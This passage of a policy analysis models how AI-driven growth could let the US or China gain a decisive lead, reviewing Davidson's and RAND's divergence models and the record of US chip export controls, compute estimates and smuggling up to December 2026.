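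If takeoff adds 28 percentage points to growth, a government that waits for it to begin can use only chip controls and access restrictions. The leader would be 27% to 62% larger than its rival by the time new chip controls took effect, and more than three times as large by the time new equipment controls did. Controls that governments had imposed years earlier would have more effect. Grunewald notes that the 2019 ban on EUV machines was clearly affecting SMIC, China's main chipmaker, by 2023.

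If the AI Futures Project is right that an AI will be able to replace human researchers in 2027, a fast takeoff would start very soon. If a government tightened chip controls in December 2026, the change would begin to affect models in 2028, while new equipment controls would begin to affect them around the end of 2031. Loosening chip controls would also take effect quickly. Tang and Tran (2026) conclude in *A Changing Export Control Landscape* that H200 sales help Chinese companies train frontier models in the short term without altering China's push to make its own chips.

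At 10 points, chip controls have time to work, and by the time equipment controls take effect, the leader is about 60% larger. New factories could also contribute, especially if takeoff is still a few years away. This is the best case for industrial policy, because growth is fast enough to create a large gap while the policy is still in force but slow enough for factories to matter.

With a 5-point growth advantage, every control can take effect in time, but it has to last. If controls worked perfectly from the end of 2026 until 2035, when the specialist expects China to be able to catch up significantly, the leader would become 54% larger than its rival. With a 10-point advantage it would become 2.3 times as large, and with a 1-point advantage only 9% larger. Grunewald thinks controls could affect access to compute into the 2030s or even the 2040s, but even then the gain from a 1-point advantage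 would be small, and lost chip sales and damaged relations could easily outweigh it.

Much of the policy debate leaves out these middle cases. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (2026) argues that loosening chip controls may be right because strict controls make sense only if superintelligence is near. It takes this framing from an article by Jake Sullivan, a former US national security adviser, and Tal Feldman, who wanted the tightest enforceable controls if AI was accelerating toward superintelligence. But AI could add 10 percentage points to growth without being superintelligent, and delaying a rival by a few years would then be worth a lot. Brookings also assumed in February 2026 that progress from scaling had stalled. OpenAI's figures have since shown pretraining loss falling much faster than before.

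### Where military and cyber effects come first

All these calculations measure power by output, which is misleading if AI changes the military balance before it changes the economy. A cyberattack or a better targeting system can matter strategically without adding to GDP. A lead that would take 14 years to double relative output might make a difference on a battlefield within one or two years.

Total compute also becomes a weaker guide to what a country can do with AI. CSIS argues that the decisive question is whether China can concentrate enough compute to support at least one dominant developer. One percent of ChinaTalk's estimate is 28,000 H100-equivalents, and Barnett's argument about open models implies that a few chips can run a frontier model once someone has trained it. A tenfold disadvantage in AI workers could cripple a national program to automate offices but still leave plenty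 of workers for an intelligence agency.

Chip controls are therefore better at limiting economy-wide use of AI than at denying a state a few military systems. They can still make training a new frontier model more expensive. RAND estimates that matching a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia B200 chips might take 300,000 Huawei Ascend 910C chips, as well as more power and harder engineering. Feith, in *AI American Dream*, argues that compute is likely to decide the competition because frontier AI increasingly benefits from scale. But a government that wanted a system badly enough could get the extra chips by taking them from civilian uses. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) likewise concludes that controls on chips and hardware alone won't stop China from developing advanced AI.

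The US government already treats some AI systems as strategically important, before they have had any clear effect on growth. Its June 2026 directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 cited national security, in a year when US growth was close to normal. 3OHA places the directive in a long series of US controls on high-performance computing that aimed to limit access to militarily useful computing power. A government with that aim has reason to act whether AI is adding 10 percentage points to growth or none, and how quickly a control takes effect matters more to it than how long the control can last.

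## Models of two competing economies

The calculations in the last section held growth rates fixed. But a leader might use its larger economy to grow even faster, and its lead would then widen by itself.

### Leads in time and leads in ideas

A *decisive strategic advantage* is a lead large enough to let one actor take over the world, whether or not it tries. In 2019, Daniel Kokotajlo argued that even a gradual takeoff could give one actor this advantage. He pictured a takeoff like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. He thought that since industrialization, a country 30 years ahead of everyone else in technology would have had such an advantage. At the faster pace, a lead of four months to three years would be enough. Leads that long are fairly common today, and he thought a company could keep one for a few years by hoarding its ideas. Spies would have only months or years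 to copy from the company, compared with the decades they had to copy from whole industrial economies.

Kokotajlo later withdrew the claim about keeping the lead. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he explains that he had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. If every project keeps its discoveries secret and progresses in proportion to the ideas it has, the leader gets further ahead in ideas, but the follower stays the same amount of time behind. If most discoveries are public, they speed up both projects, and the time gap shrinks.

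If the leader's technology is 16% better than the follower's and technology improves by 5% a year, the follower needs three years to reach the leader's present level. If public discoveries raise both sides' pace to 50% a year and the leader stays 16% ahead, the follower needs only about four months. Unless the leader makes much of the progress itself, keeping a three-year lead while progress speeds up tenfold is therefore almost as hard as extending a three-year lead to 30 years would have been in the 20th century. Kokotajlo still thinks a company that did 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably gain a decisive advantage. Paul Christiano, who had doubted the original argument, agreed that a major country could pull ahead in this way but not that a company could.

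Later modelers have continued to measure the follower's lag in time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) defines the follower's *calendar lag* as the time since the leader was at the follower's current level. The follower starts six months behind and advances through its own research and diffusion from the leader.

Even if Kokotajlo is right about the 30 years, a decisive lead would have to be much longer at middle growth rates than in his scenario. Thirty years of growth at 2% make an economy 1.8 times as large. If technology advances in step with output, an equivalent lead would be about nine years at 7% growth, five years at 12%, and a little over two years at 30%. Few companies or countries could keep a secret for nine years.

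### When larger economies grow faster

Tom Davidson asks in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) whether a country that led in AI could gain a decisive advantage through growth alone. It could not if both it and its rival grew at the same constant rate, because their relative sizes would never change. At equal growth rates, a US economy eight times as large as Britain's would still be eight times as large after a century.

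Davidson expects growth to accelerate after artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any work a person can, because countries could then spend their output on more AI workers. His charts use the equation

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is the economy's starting size, t is time in years and k is a constant. The growth rate at any moment is kY, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast.

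Suppose one economy starts at size 2 and another at size 1, and k is 0.02. They begin by growing at 4% and 2% a year. After ten years, the leader is 2.7 times as large as the follower and growing at 6.7%. After 20 years, it is six times as large and growing at 20%, while the follower is growing at 3.3%. After 24 years it is 26 times as large, and a year later the equation makes its size infinite, so the last few years are not a forecast. The ratio triples while the leader's growth is in the middle range, but nearly all of the leader's rise to total dominance happens after its growth has become explosive.

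This can happen even if being larger doesn't make an economy grow faster. If both countries follow the same accelerating path, the follower stays a fixed number of years behind, but the leader grows more and more in that number of years. An economy 50% larger than its rival is about 14 years ahead when both grow at 3%. The table shows how much larger the leader would be after at least 14 years of growth at higher rates. The last column shows how long an economy would take to recover from losing two-thirds of its output, which matters for one of Davidson's replies below.

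| Annual growth | Leader's size compared with a follower 14 years behind | Years to recover from losing two-thirds of output |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1.5 times | 37 |
| 7% | 2.6 times | 16 |
| 12% | 4.9 times | 10 |
| 30% | 39 times | 4 |
| 41% (doubling every two years) | 128 times | 3 |

Davidson says that output would have to double every couple of years for one country to make up almost the whole world economy. He thinks growth that fast is possible, and that doubling times of weeks may be too.

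### Trade, self-sufficiency and copying

Davidson's equation treats each country as a closed economy. Countries that trade grow partly from their combined output, so the largest trading bloc has the advantage. The United States produces about 25% of world output, and if the rest of the world traded freely without it, the other 75% would outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output before it can cut the others off without falling behind.

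Davidson thinks the United States could come to produce more than half of world output. Britain's share rose eightfold between 1500 and 1900, from 1% to 8%. If the ratio of US output to everyone else's rose by the same factor, from 1:3 to 8:3, the US share would be about 72%. The precedent is weak, since Britain's rise took four centuries and never brought it near half. It is easier to imagine a bloc producing more than half. By Davidson's figures, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia already do so by a small margin, though losing one of the larger members would put the bloc below half.

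No country makes everything it needs. If the United States stopped trading, it would have to rediscover much of what ASML knows before it could make advanced chips. Davidson imagines that a sudden break might cut every country's output to a third. A leader with more than half of world output would keep its share and could still outgrow the rest. It could also separate gradually, or get favorable terms by threatening to separate. He argues that the sacrifice would be small because an economy that doubled every year, or every week, would soon recover the lost output.

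This argument does not work at intermediate growth rates. Recovering from a threefold loss takes 16 years at 7% growth and about ten at 12%, and few governments would survive the first year. A leader in an intermediate takeoff would therefore have strong reasons to keep trading, including with countries that trade with its rival.

Davidson takes copying more seriously than either of these objections. A leader has to discover new technologies, while others can study its products, hire its people or train on its models' outputs. Japan and China grew quickly in the 20th century partly because they could adopt what richer countries had already developed. When OpenAI announced its o1 reasoning model, it published a graph of performance against the compute used to answer questions, and Davidson thinks the announcement alone made similar systems much easier to build.

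Companies in the leading country would also spread the technology. AI could supply designs and instructions, but most of the world's factories, machines and manual workers are in other countries. For example, American AI companies would compete to sell their services to German manufacturers, who would build the new robots in Germany. The US government could forbid those sales, but American firms would lose revenue, and Chinese competitors might take their customers.

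Kokotajlo expects copying to matter less. If a leader's AI does research at 100 times the human pace, competitors who reverse-engineer its products would still work at human speed, and what they learn would soon be out of date. Davidson agrees that this could happen if competitors had no comparable AI, but he expects them to buy or build fairly strong systems, which would speed up copying too. Davidson's assumption looks more realistic in an intermediate takeoff, because a new product would stay useful for years and competitors would have time to learn how to make it.

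Davidson concludes that a leading country or bloc could probably outgrow the world, but only if it started with more than half of world output, accepted short-term losses, coordinated its own companies and worked hard to stop technology from spreading. He thinks the most likely way is for the United States and its allies to extend their export controls on AI chips in order to outgrow authoritarian countries. A small group that had seized power might also try. He is least certain how quickly others would copy the technology and how hard a government would try to stop them.

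### RAND's equations

Davidson doesn't quantify the strength of copying. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the research organization RAND, Sytsma (2026) weighs copying and other forces that close a gap against the forces that widen it. A *decisive economic advantage* is a lead that reinforces itself until the follower can't restore the balance on a relevant timescale. It doesn't have to bring military dominance.

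The model has a leader and a follower, which can be countries or blocs, and follows the gaps between them. Each gap is the natural logarithm of the leader's level divided by the follower's. A gap of 0 means the two are equal, 0.7 means the leader has about twice as much, and 4.6 means it has 100 times as much. There are three main gaps: technology quality (Δx), deployment, or how much effective labor AI adds to the economy (Δz), and hardware for running AI (Δh). They change over time according to these equations:

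dΔx/dt = φ + λx Δx + β × min(Δz, Δh)

dΔz/dt = ξ + ρ Δx + λz Δz − τ × max(Δz − Δh, 0)

dΔh/dt = ψ + μ Δy + λh Δh

Δy is the gap in income per person. Sytsma drew the other values at random from these ranges:

| Symbol | Meaning | Range |
|---|---|---|
| φ, ξ, ψ | The leader's temporary head start in technology, deployment and hardware | 0 to 1 each |
| λx | How fast a technology gap closes (negative) or widens (positive) by itself | −0.30 to 0.50 |
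| λz | How fast a deployment gap closes by itself | −0.36 to −0.09 |
| λh | How fast a hardware gap closes by itself | −0.37 to −0.10 |
| β | How much wider deployment improves technology, for example by supplying data | 0 to 1 |
| ρ | How much better technology increases deployment | 0 to 1 |
| μ | How much higher income increases hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 |
| τ | How strongly a hardware shortage holds back deployment | 0.1 to 0.9 |

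In the first equation, the leader learns only from AI it can run, so the equation uses the smaller of the deployment and hardware gaps. In the second, the last term slows deployment when the deployment gap exceeds the hardware gap.

Income depends on technology, deployment and ordinary capital, such as buildings and machines:

Δy = 0.3 Δκ + 0.7 (Δx + Δz)

Here Δκ is the gap in capital per person, and Δh replaces Δz when hardware is scarce. If investors respond at once, capital rises in step with productivity and the full productivity gap shows up in income. If they respond slowly, only 70% of the gap does at first. Slow investment delays a growing lead but can't stop it when hardware is plentiful.

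### Two ways to diverge without an intelligence explosion

If λx is positive, a lead in technology widens by itself. Sytsma calls this an intelligence explosion, although the term usually means AI progress that speeds itself up, which could happen in both countries at once. If λx is negative, the follower catches up in technology when nothing else interferes, but the leader can still pull away in two ways.

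When hardware is plentiful, the gap widens if

βρ > λx λz

The left side measures how strongly better technology and wider deployment reinforce each other. The right side measures how quickly the two gaps would close by themselves. Both λs are negative, so their product is positive.

Suppose both λs are −0.2, so that each gap alone would halve in about three and a half years, and the product of the λs is 0.04. If β and ρ are both 0.1, their product is 0.01, which is less than 0.04, and the follower catches up. If both are 0.3, their product is 0.09, and the gaps eventually grow by 10% a year. Since the gaps are logarithms, doubling one turns a twofold lead into a fourfold lead, and doubling it again gives a sixteenfold lead.

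When hardware is scarce and investors respond at once, the condition is

βμ > λx (λh + μ)

The leader uses its higher income to buy more hardware and run more AI. The experience it gains improves its technology, which raises its income again. A hardware shortage slows the leader at first but can later protect it, because the poorer follower can't afford to catch up.

Whether this loop sustains itself depends on how much income goes into hardware. If λx and λh are both −0.2, β has to exceed 0.2 when μ is 0.1, and 0.6 when μ is 0.05. Sytsma chose the range for μ to represent extra spending on AI infrastructure between 0.3% and 10% of GDP a year. The top of that range is comparable to a wartime mobilization. If US data center spending, which Furman puts at 2.5% of GDP, corresponds to a μ of 0.025, β would have to exceed 1.4, which is outside the model's range. But if both gaps closed half as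 fast, a β of 0.3 would be enough. Nobody has measured these rates for AI, and Sytsma describes β and ρ as entirely without empirical precedent.

### What happened in the simulations

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations of 20 years each, with head starts of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months and fast or slow investment. In about 21% of runs, the forces that close the gap were stronger than those that widen it, and the follower tended to catch up. In the other 79%, the gap tended to widen. The leader became at least 100 times as rich as the follower in 51% of all runs. If the two start equal, the leader would have to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster for 20 years to get that far ahead.

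Longer head starts widened the gaps but hardly changed how often the economies diverged. With fast investment, increasing the head start from 3 to 24 months raised the share of 100-fold gaps from 46% to 62%. A longer head start makes the lead larger when the feedback begins to dominate, but whether that lead then grows or fades depends on the feedback.

Of the 2,024 runs that reached a 100-fold gap, 1,942 (96%) included an intelligence explosion. The loop from income to hardware drove another 80. The loop between technology and deployment drove only two, because leaders that started on that path usually ran short of hardware as deployment grew. Runs with an intelligence explosion took about ten years on average to reach the gap, and the others generally took longer.

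These percentages depend heavily on the ranges. Sytsma drew λx evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so about 2,500 of the 4,000 runs (62.5%) had a positive value, which guarantees divergence in the model. Of the remaining 1,500 or so, about 44% diverged, and only 82, or 5.5%, reached a 100-fold gap. If the range had stopped at zero, the main result would have been that most leads fade and extreme ones are rare.

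The upper limit of 0.50 is also questionable. Sytsma starts from the recent pace of software progress and assumes that automated research quadruples it and that only an eighth of the extra progress becomes a lasting lead, which gives about 0.5 a year. But this is the speed at which the leader would pull away, whereas the model uses it as the rate at which the gap compounds. The two are equal only when the leader's technology is already about 2.7 times as good as the follower's.

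If the leader starts 28% ahead and pulls away at a constant 0.5 a year, its technology is about 190 times as good as the follower's after ten years. If the gap itself compounds at 0.5 a year, the leader's technology becomes 13 quadrillion times as good over the same period. Sytsma notes that if followers learned faster when they were further behind, the model would often settle at a large but finite gap instead.

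Among runs that diverged without reaching a 100-fold gap, the leader was only about 30% richer on average after 20 years, which is what a growth advantage of 1.3 percentage points a year would produce. Few of these runs, therefore, ended with even a fivefold gap. For comparison, after 20 years a leader growing at 7% a year would be 2.6 times as large as an initially equal rival growing at 2%, and a leader growing at 12% would be 6.5 times as large. The simulations rarely ended near those values, partly because a compounding gap passes through them quickly.

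### When the follower intervenes

Sytsma also tested two policies the follower could use to try to prevent a 100-fold gap, starting when the leader became five times as rich. Under *full-stack denial*, the follower restricts the leader's access to compute and ability to expand. Under *ecosystem containment*, it keeps the leader's AI out of other countries' markets through standards, purchasing rules and similar measures. The table shows how often each policy prevented a 100-fold gap within the 20 years.

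| Follower's policy | Strength | No intelligence explosion | Intelligence explosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | Weak | 30.1% | 3.0% |
| Full-stack denial | Medium | 67.5% | 6.2% |
| Full-stack denial | Strong | 92.8% | 11.5% |
| Ecosystem containment | Weak | 9.6% | 0.3% |
| Ecosystem containment | Medium | 14.5% | 0.6% |
| Ecosystem containment | Strong | 19.3% | 0.8% |

Denial works much better than containment because it weakens several links at once. Medium denial cuts β and μ by a fifth, raises τ by 40%, and lowers λx by 0.04 and λh by 0.02. When it failed to prevent a 100-fold gap, it delayed the gap by an average of 4.9 years in cases without an explosion and 0.9 years in cases with one. Earlier action helped, especially against explosions. Strong denial prevented about a quarter of the explosive cases if the follower started early enough.

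The 67.5% figure comes from only about 82 simulation runs, of which roughly 55 succeeded. All of these runs also came from an unusual part of the range, where the feedback was strong enough to produce a 100-fold gap without an explosion.

The policies may have prevented few explosions as much because their assumed effects were small as because explosions are hard to prevent. Weak, medium and strong denial subtract 0.02, 0.04 and 0.06 from λx, which makes it negative in 4%, 8% and 12% of the positive draws. The policies prevented similar shares of explosions (3.0%, 6.2% and 11.5%). A policy that slowed the leader's research by more would have looked more effective, though Sytsma gives no evidence about how large an effect a real policy would have.

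The bigger difficulty in applying these results to chip controls is that the follower imposes the restrictions in Sytsma's simulations, whereas American chip controls are the leader's restrictions on the follower. China's controls on rare earths match Sytsma's denial policy more closely, since a follower is using its hold on an input to pressure the leader. The 67.5% figure from the simulations therefore can't be applied to American export controls.

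### If people still do some of the work

The main model assumes that AI can replace human labor perfectly, so more AI always adds to output in full proportion. An appendix relaxes this by letting the two be imperfect substitutes. The percentage gain in effective labor from 1% more AI work is then

(ηa)^ε / (1 + (ηa)^ε), where ε = (σ − 1)/σ

Here ηa is the amount of AI work for each unit of human work, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between them. Sytsma concludes that bottlenecks from human labor fade as AI spreads, because this gain rises toward 1%.

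That conclusion holds only if σ is above 1. Suppose AI does nine units of work for every unit that people do. If σ is 2, another 1% of AI work adds 0.75% to effective labor. If σ is 0.5, it adds only 0.1%, and the gain keeps shrinking as AI spreads. Jones and Tonetti's figure for tasks is below 1, and so is GATE's. These figures don't apply directly, because AI that could do every task would replace human labor perfectly even if the tasks were poor substitutes for each other. But they suggest that while some essential work still needs people, as it probably would in an intermediate takeoff, the leader could have far more AI workers than the follower and gain little extra income to reinvest.

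The simulation in *Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness* (2025) instead suggests that China could benefit as AI becomes more independent. The United States keeps a stable lead while AI is a tool that helps people work. Once AI can produce things independently, growth depends mostly on the number and ability of AI agents, and China has considerable potential to catch up because both are rising quickly there. A chip shortage would limit how many agents China could run, so this result is a reason to expect chip controls, if they work, to matter more as AI becomes more independent.

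### Applying the model to a leader's export controls

Sytsma didn't simulate export controls by the leader, but the equations suggest that a control adding to the hardware gap for a few years would act like the head start ψ, making the lead larger without changing whether it reinforces itself. If the lead doesn't reinforce itself, the hardware gap would start closing when the control ends. With nothing else to sustain it, the gap would halve in two to seven years across Sytsma's range for λh.

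A control that keeps slowing the follower's efforts to catch up could have a more lasting effect, because it would move λh closer to zero. In the earlier example with μ at 0.05, changing λh from −0.2 to −0.15 would lower the β needed for divergence from 0.6 to 0.4. Restrictions on chipmaking equipment are meant to work this way, but they could have the opposite effect if they pushed the follower to build its own industry sooner. The model also leaves out trade, so it doesn't include the income the leader loses when its companies can't sell their chips.

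The equations include only gaps between the two economies, so they can't show how these results depend on the growth rate. A leader growing at 7% against a follower at 2% looks almost the same as a leader growing at 36% against a follower at 30%. But the equations can be combined with the growth rates in the last section. After five years with 5 percentage points of additional growth, the leader is 27% larger than a rival that started at the same size. With μ at 0.05, that income gap widens the hardware gap by only about 1.2% a year. Even after five years with 28 additional points, the hardware gap widens by only about 6% a year.

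Those effects are small given that the world's stock of AI chips has tripled each year. By contrast, the H200 chips that Chinese companies have reportedly ordered could cut an American compute lead of 5 to 1 to about 3 to 1. At 1.2% a year, the extra income would take more than 40 years to restore the 5 to 1 lead. At middle rates, then, a lead in compute depends mainly on how much each country chooses to invest and which chips it can buy, and an early economic lead would add little to it for many years.

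## What chip controls have done so far

The United States has limited China's access to AI chips since October 2022, so China is the main case for observing how compute controls work in practice. The record is hard to interpret because the US government has tightened and loosened the rules several times, and many restricted chips have reached China anyway. In 2026 the Chinese government also began holding back American chips that the US government was willing to let companies sell.

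### From the first ban to the rules of December 2026

In October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that writes the chip controls, cut off sales to China of Nvidia's best AI chips and of much of the equipment for making advanced chips. Nvidia responded with weaker versions, the A800 and H800, which Chinese companies bought until BIS blocked those too in October 2023. Nvidia then designed the much slower H20. In December 2024, BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking equipment, including some that foreign companies make with American technology.

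The Biden administration issued its most far-reaching chip controls in its last days. Its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have sorted countries into tiers and required licenses for chip exports to most of them. The rule also included a control on the weights of certain advanced closed models, which the Bureau of Industry and Security described as new. American companies and allied governments protested. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

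Trump then allowed some chip sales to China again. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) took effect in January. The bureau had presumed it would deny licenses for Nvidia's H200 and similar chips, but it now judges each application separately. The exporter must show that sales to China won't delay American orders, and an independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment. Total shipments of a chip to China can't exceed half the number shipped to customers in the United States. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Washington approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. On their way to China, the chips passed through the United States, where they incurred a 25% tariff.

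While easing sales of the H200, BIS restricted other ways of getting advanced computing power. On May 31, 2026, it confirmed that Chinese-owned companies need licenses for advanced chips wherever the companies are based. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) describes an 18-month gap in enforcement that may have let such companies buy Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips without a license, though Trump administration officials dispute that the gap existed. In November, BIS issued a rule on rented computing power. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule is meant to keep companies from using data centers in third countries to get around the restrictions.

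The November rule applies when a data center, or a group of linked ones, supplies Chinese-owned companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". A chip's total processing performance is its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is around 760 H100s, far fewer than the 10,000 to 100,000 chips that may go into a frontier training run.

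| What a Chinese company wants | US rule in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Nvidia's newest chips | License required, and BIS presumes it will refuse, even for subsidiaries abroad |
| H200s and weaker chips | Case-by-case review for use in China; BIS presumes it will refuse subsidiaries elsewhere |
| Rented computing power | Suppliers need a license to send chips to any data center that exceeds the threshold |
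| High-bandwidth memory and advanced chipmaking equipment | License required under rules from 2022 to 2024 |
| Weights of American models | No standing license requirement, since BIS withdrew the 2025 one in November |

According to Morrison Foerster, data centers that already supply Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days from November 19, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license.

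The H200 trade had stopped by then. On November 17, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the previous quarter but was no longer shipping them. She gave no reason. Beijing had already restricted imports to reduce China's dependence on American technology. According to a Reuters report on AsiaOne, about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong while the Chinese government withheld approval. Several large Chinese internet companies had received only about 10,000 each. The orders for more than 2 million H200s could have cut the American lead in compute from 5 to 1 to about 3 to 1, but they have had little effect so far.

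### Counting each side's compute

CSIS's figures of 14.3 million American and 4.6 million Chinese AI accelerators at the end of 2025 were projections based on data from the research firm SemiAnalysis. CSIS assumed that expected deliveries arrived despite changing rules, and it left out smuggled chips and foreign cloud services. The American total includes Google, Amazon and AMD chips as well as Nvidia's. The analysis also gives 4.8 million for China in one place, but the components of the Chinese total add up to 4.6 million.

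Most of those Chinese chips are weak. The table converts them to H100-equivalents based on their peak speed on 8-bit numbers, as ChinaTalk does. The conversion rates are approximate and come from the chips' published specifications.

| Chips in China | Number | H100-equivalents per chip | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A800 and H800 | 0.8 million | 0.3 to 1 | 0.2 to 0.8 million |
| Nvidia H20 and similar | 1.9 million | 0.15 | 0.3 million |
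| Huawei Ascend 910B and 910C | 1.9 million | 0.3 to 0.8 | 0.6 to 1.5 million |
| Total | 4.6 million | | 1.1 to 2.6 million |

If the United States held about three-quarters of the world's 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026, it had around 11 million. A lead of 3 to 1 in chips therefore becomes a lead of between 4 to 1 and 10 to 1 in computing power. Peak speed is also an imperfect measure. The H20 calculates slowly but reads its memory faster than an H100, so its score of 0.15 understates how well it runs models for users.

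Other researchers have used different methods. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) adds up known large clusters and gives the United States about 75% of their performance and China 15%. Such data cover only 10% to 20% of the world's clusters by performance, according to *US vs China*, an online comparison of the two countries. Epoch AI's October 2026 estimate relies on customs records, because factories in Taiwan package nearly all advanced AI chips. The estimate, as reported by the Taiwanese outlet yam News, gives the United States 72% of the compute that buyers have acquired since 2022, and 78% in the first half of 2026. China has 18% of the chips but only about 10% of the compute, so the average chip in China has about half the computing power of the average chip elsewhere. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the American advantage at 9 to 1.

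| Estimate | What it measures | American lead |
|---|---|---|
| CSIS | Number of chips, end of 2025 | 3 to 1 |
| *Trends in AI Supercomputers* | Performance of known clusters, 2025 | 5 to 1 |
| Epoch AI, via yam News | Compute acquired since 2022 | 7 to 1 |
| Parrack | AI compute, October 2026 | 9 to 1 |

ChinaTalk's two estimates came from researchers who agreed not to compare results until both had finished. One added up chip shipments, smuggling reports, domestic production and Western cloud access, and got 2.7 million H100-equivalents. The other estimated how much computing Chinese users and developers need, and got 2.8 million. The second researcher admits to much "vibes-based guessing" and warns that both estimates could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out.

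A reasonable working estimate is that the United States has about seven times as much computing power as China. This figure covers compute that each country owns or holds, and mostly doesn't reflect how much Chinese companies rent.

### Smuggled chips and rented ones

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The median estimate of 660,000 would be roughly a third of all the compute in the country. Smuggling explains much of the disagreement between estimates of China's share of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*, which excludes smuggled chips, puts Chinese companies' share at just over 5% at the end of 2025. Adding 660,000 H100-equivalents would almost double that share.

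Trade statistics give some independent support. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* compares Chinese and Malaysian records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports. At $25,000 a chip, the difference would pay for at most about 130,000 chips, a fifth of the median estimate. Either the rest came by other routes or the median is too high.

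Renting compute could matter more than smuggling chips, and outsiders know much less about it. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* puts the amount rented between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. The low figure would add about as much compute as smuggling does, while the high figure would give Chinese companies access to nearly as much as the United States owns. The high figure is an upper bound. It equals more than half of the compute that the main American cloud companies hold, and those companies have many other customers. Cloud providers may know the true figure, but they don't publish it, and the post's author isn't aware of them reporting it to the US government.

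This uncertainty makes the controls hard to judge. A Chinese developer with a good model might have built it with few chips and clever methods, or might have rented 50,000 chips in another country. The November rule should reduce the uncertainty, because it will require suppliers to find out who uses large amounts of compute before shipping more chips.

### Effects on models, users, chipmaking and investment

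Chinese models are close to the frontier. In November 2026, Dan Wang wrote in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, for the Hoover Institution, that American laboratories lead by six to nine months. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, also puts the possible gap at up to nine months. *US vs China* gives a gap of 2.7 percentage points between the two countries' best models, compared with 17.5 to 31.6 points in early 2023. It cites Stanford's AI Index and the Arena leaderboard, which ranks models by users' votes, so the earlier and later figures may not come from the same test. Scores also converge as models approach the maximum on a test, even if the weaker model hasn't caught up.

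When progress speeds up, the same lag in months means a larger gap in ability. At the doubled pace that METR estimated for Anthropic, nine months brings as much progress as a year and a half did before.

The number of chatbot users is a poor sign of whether a country is short of compute. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 OpenAI split its 1.7 million H100-equivalents about evenly between research and serving around a billion users. The half used for serving comes to roughly 850 H100-equivalents per million users. At this rate, half of a Chinese stock of 2 million H100-equivalents could serve more than a billion people. A shortage would first affect heavier uses, such as running agents all day in offices and factories. At the same rate, the 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong that Beijing is holding back could serve about 700 million people.

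Chinese models can also reach users without Chinese chips. Many Chinese developers publish their weights, so anyone with a data center can run their models. Bresnick argues that American strength in chips and cloud services helps those models spread (*Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, 2026). The November rule covers computing for Chinese-owned companies, so it would not seem to stop a Brazilian company from running a Chinese model for its own customers. China gains influence this way, but the company that runs the model keeps much of the revenue, and the work gets done in Brazil.

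Domestic chip production has grown despite the controls. In 2022, SMIC produced chips in the 7-nanometer class, well beyond what experts had thought possible, by exposing each wafer several times with older machines. CSIS projected 1.9 million Huawei chips over 2024 and 2025, 40% of its total for China. This projection doesn't show how many chips China would have made without the controls. Huawei might have sold fewer AI chips if Chinese companies could have bought Nvidia's, but it could also have had its chips made in Taiwan on better equipment. CSIS also repeats claims that Huawei has a prototype EUV machine and aims to produce 5-nanometer chips in volume by 2027. An EUV machine that ran reliably in a factory would remove one of the tightest limits on Chinese production, but a prototype is still far from that.

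The evidence on investment is thinner. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reports that China has three of the 60 largest AI data centers that are operating or under construction. That is 5% of the sites, though China has about 10% of the world's compute. China's compute may be spread over smaller sites, or some of its large sites may be hidden, which CSIS thinks is likely. Electricity probably doesn't explain the shortfall, since *US vs China* describes power as a tighter limit on new compute in the United States. Chinese companies have less capital than their American competitors, and the controls leave them fewer good chips to buy. Both would reduce investment, and the totals don't show how much each contributes.

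### Why the gap in models is so narrow

If Chinese developers had one-seventh of the compute for each model and equally good algorithms, they would be about ten months behind, because effective compute at the frontier has been growing about tenfold a year. Many people see the observed gap of six to nine months as proof that the controls have failed, but it is only slightly smaller than the gap a sevenfold shortage would produce. The shortage doesn't explain how Chinese developers kept up in algorithms, or why they did a little better than their chips would suggest.

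*Distillation*, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, may be part of the answer. It saves a lot of compute because the student model learns from finished answers and doesn't have to discover everything by trial and error. American developers have accused DeepSeek and other Chinese companies of distilling their models. The technique is standard, and American companies use it too, though usually on their own models.

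Distillation would leave the follower some months behind, because it can't start until the stronger model is available. The size of the gap therefore doesn't show whether distillation or a chip shortage explains it. If the leading companies kept their best models for internal research during a takeoff, distillation would stop working, but a chip shortage would have the same effect as before.

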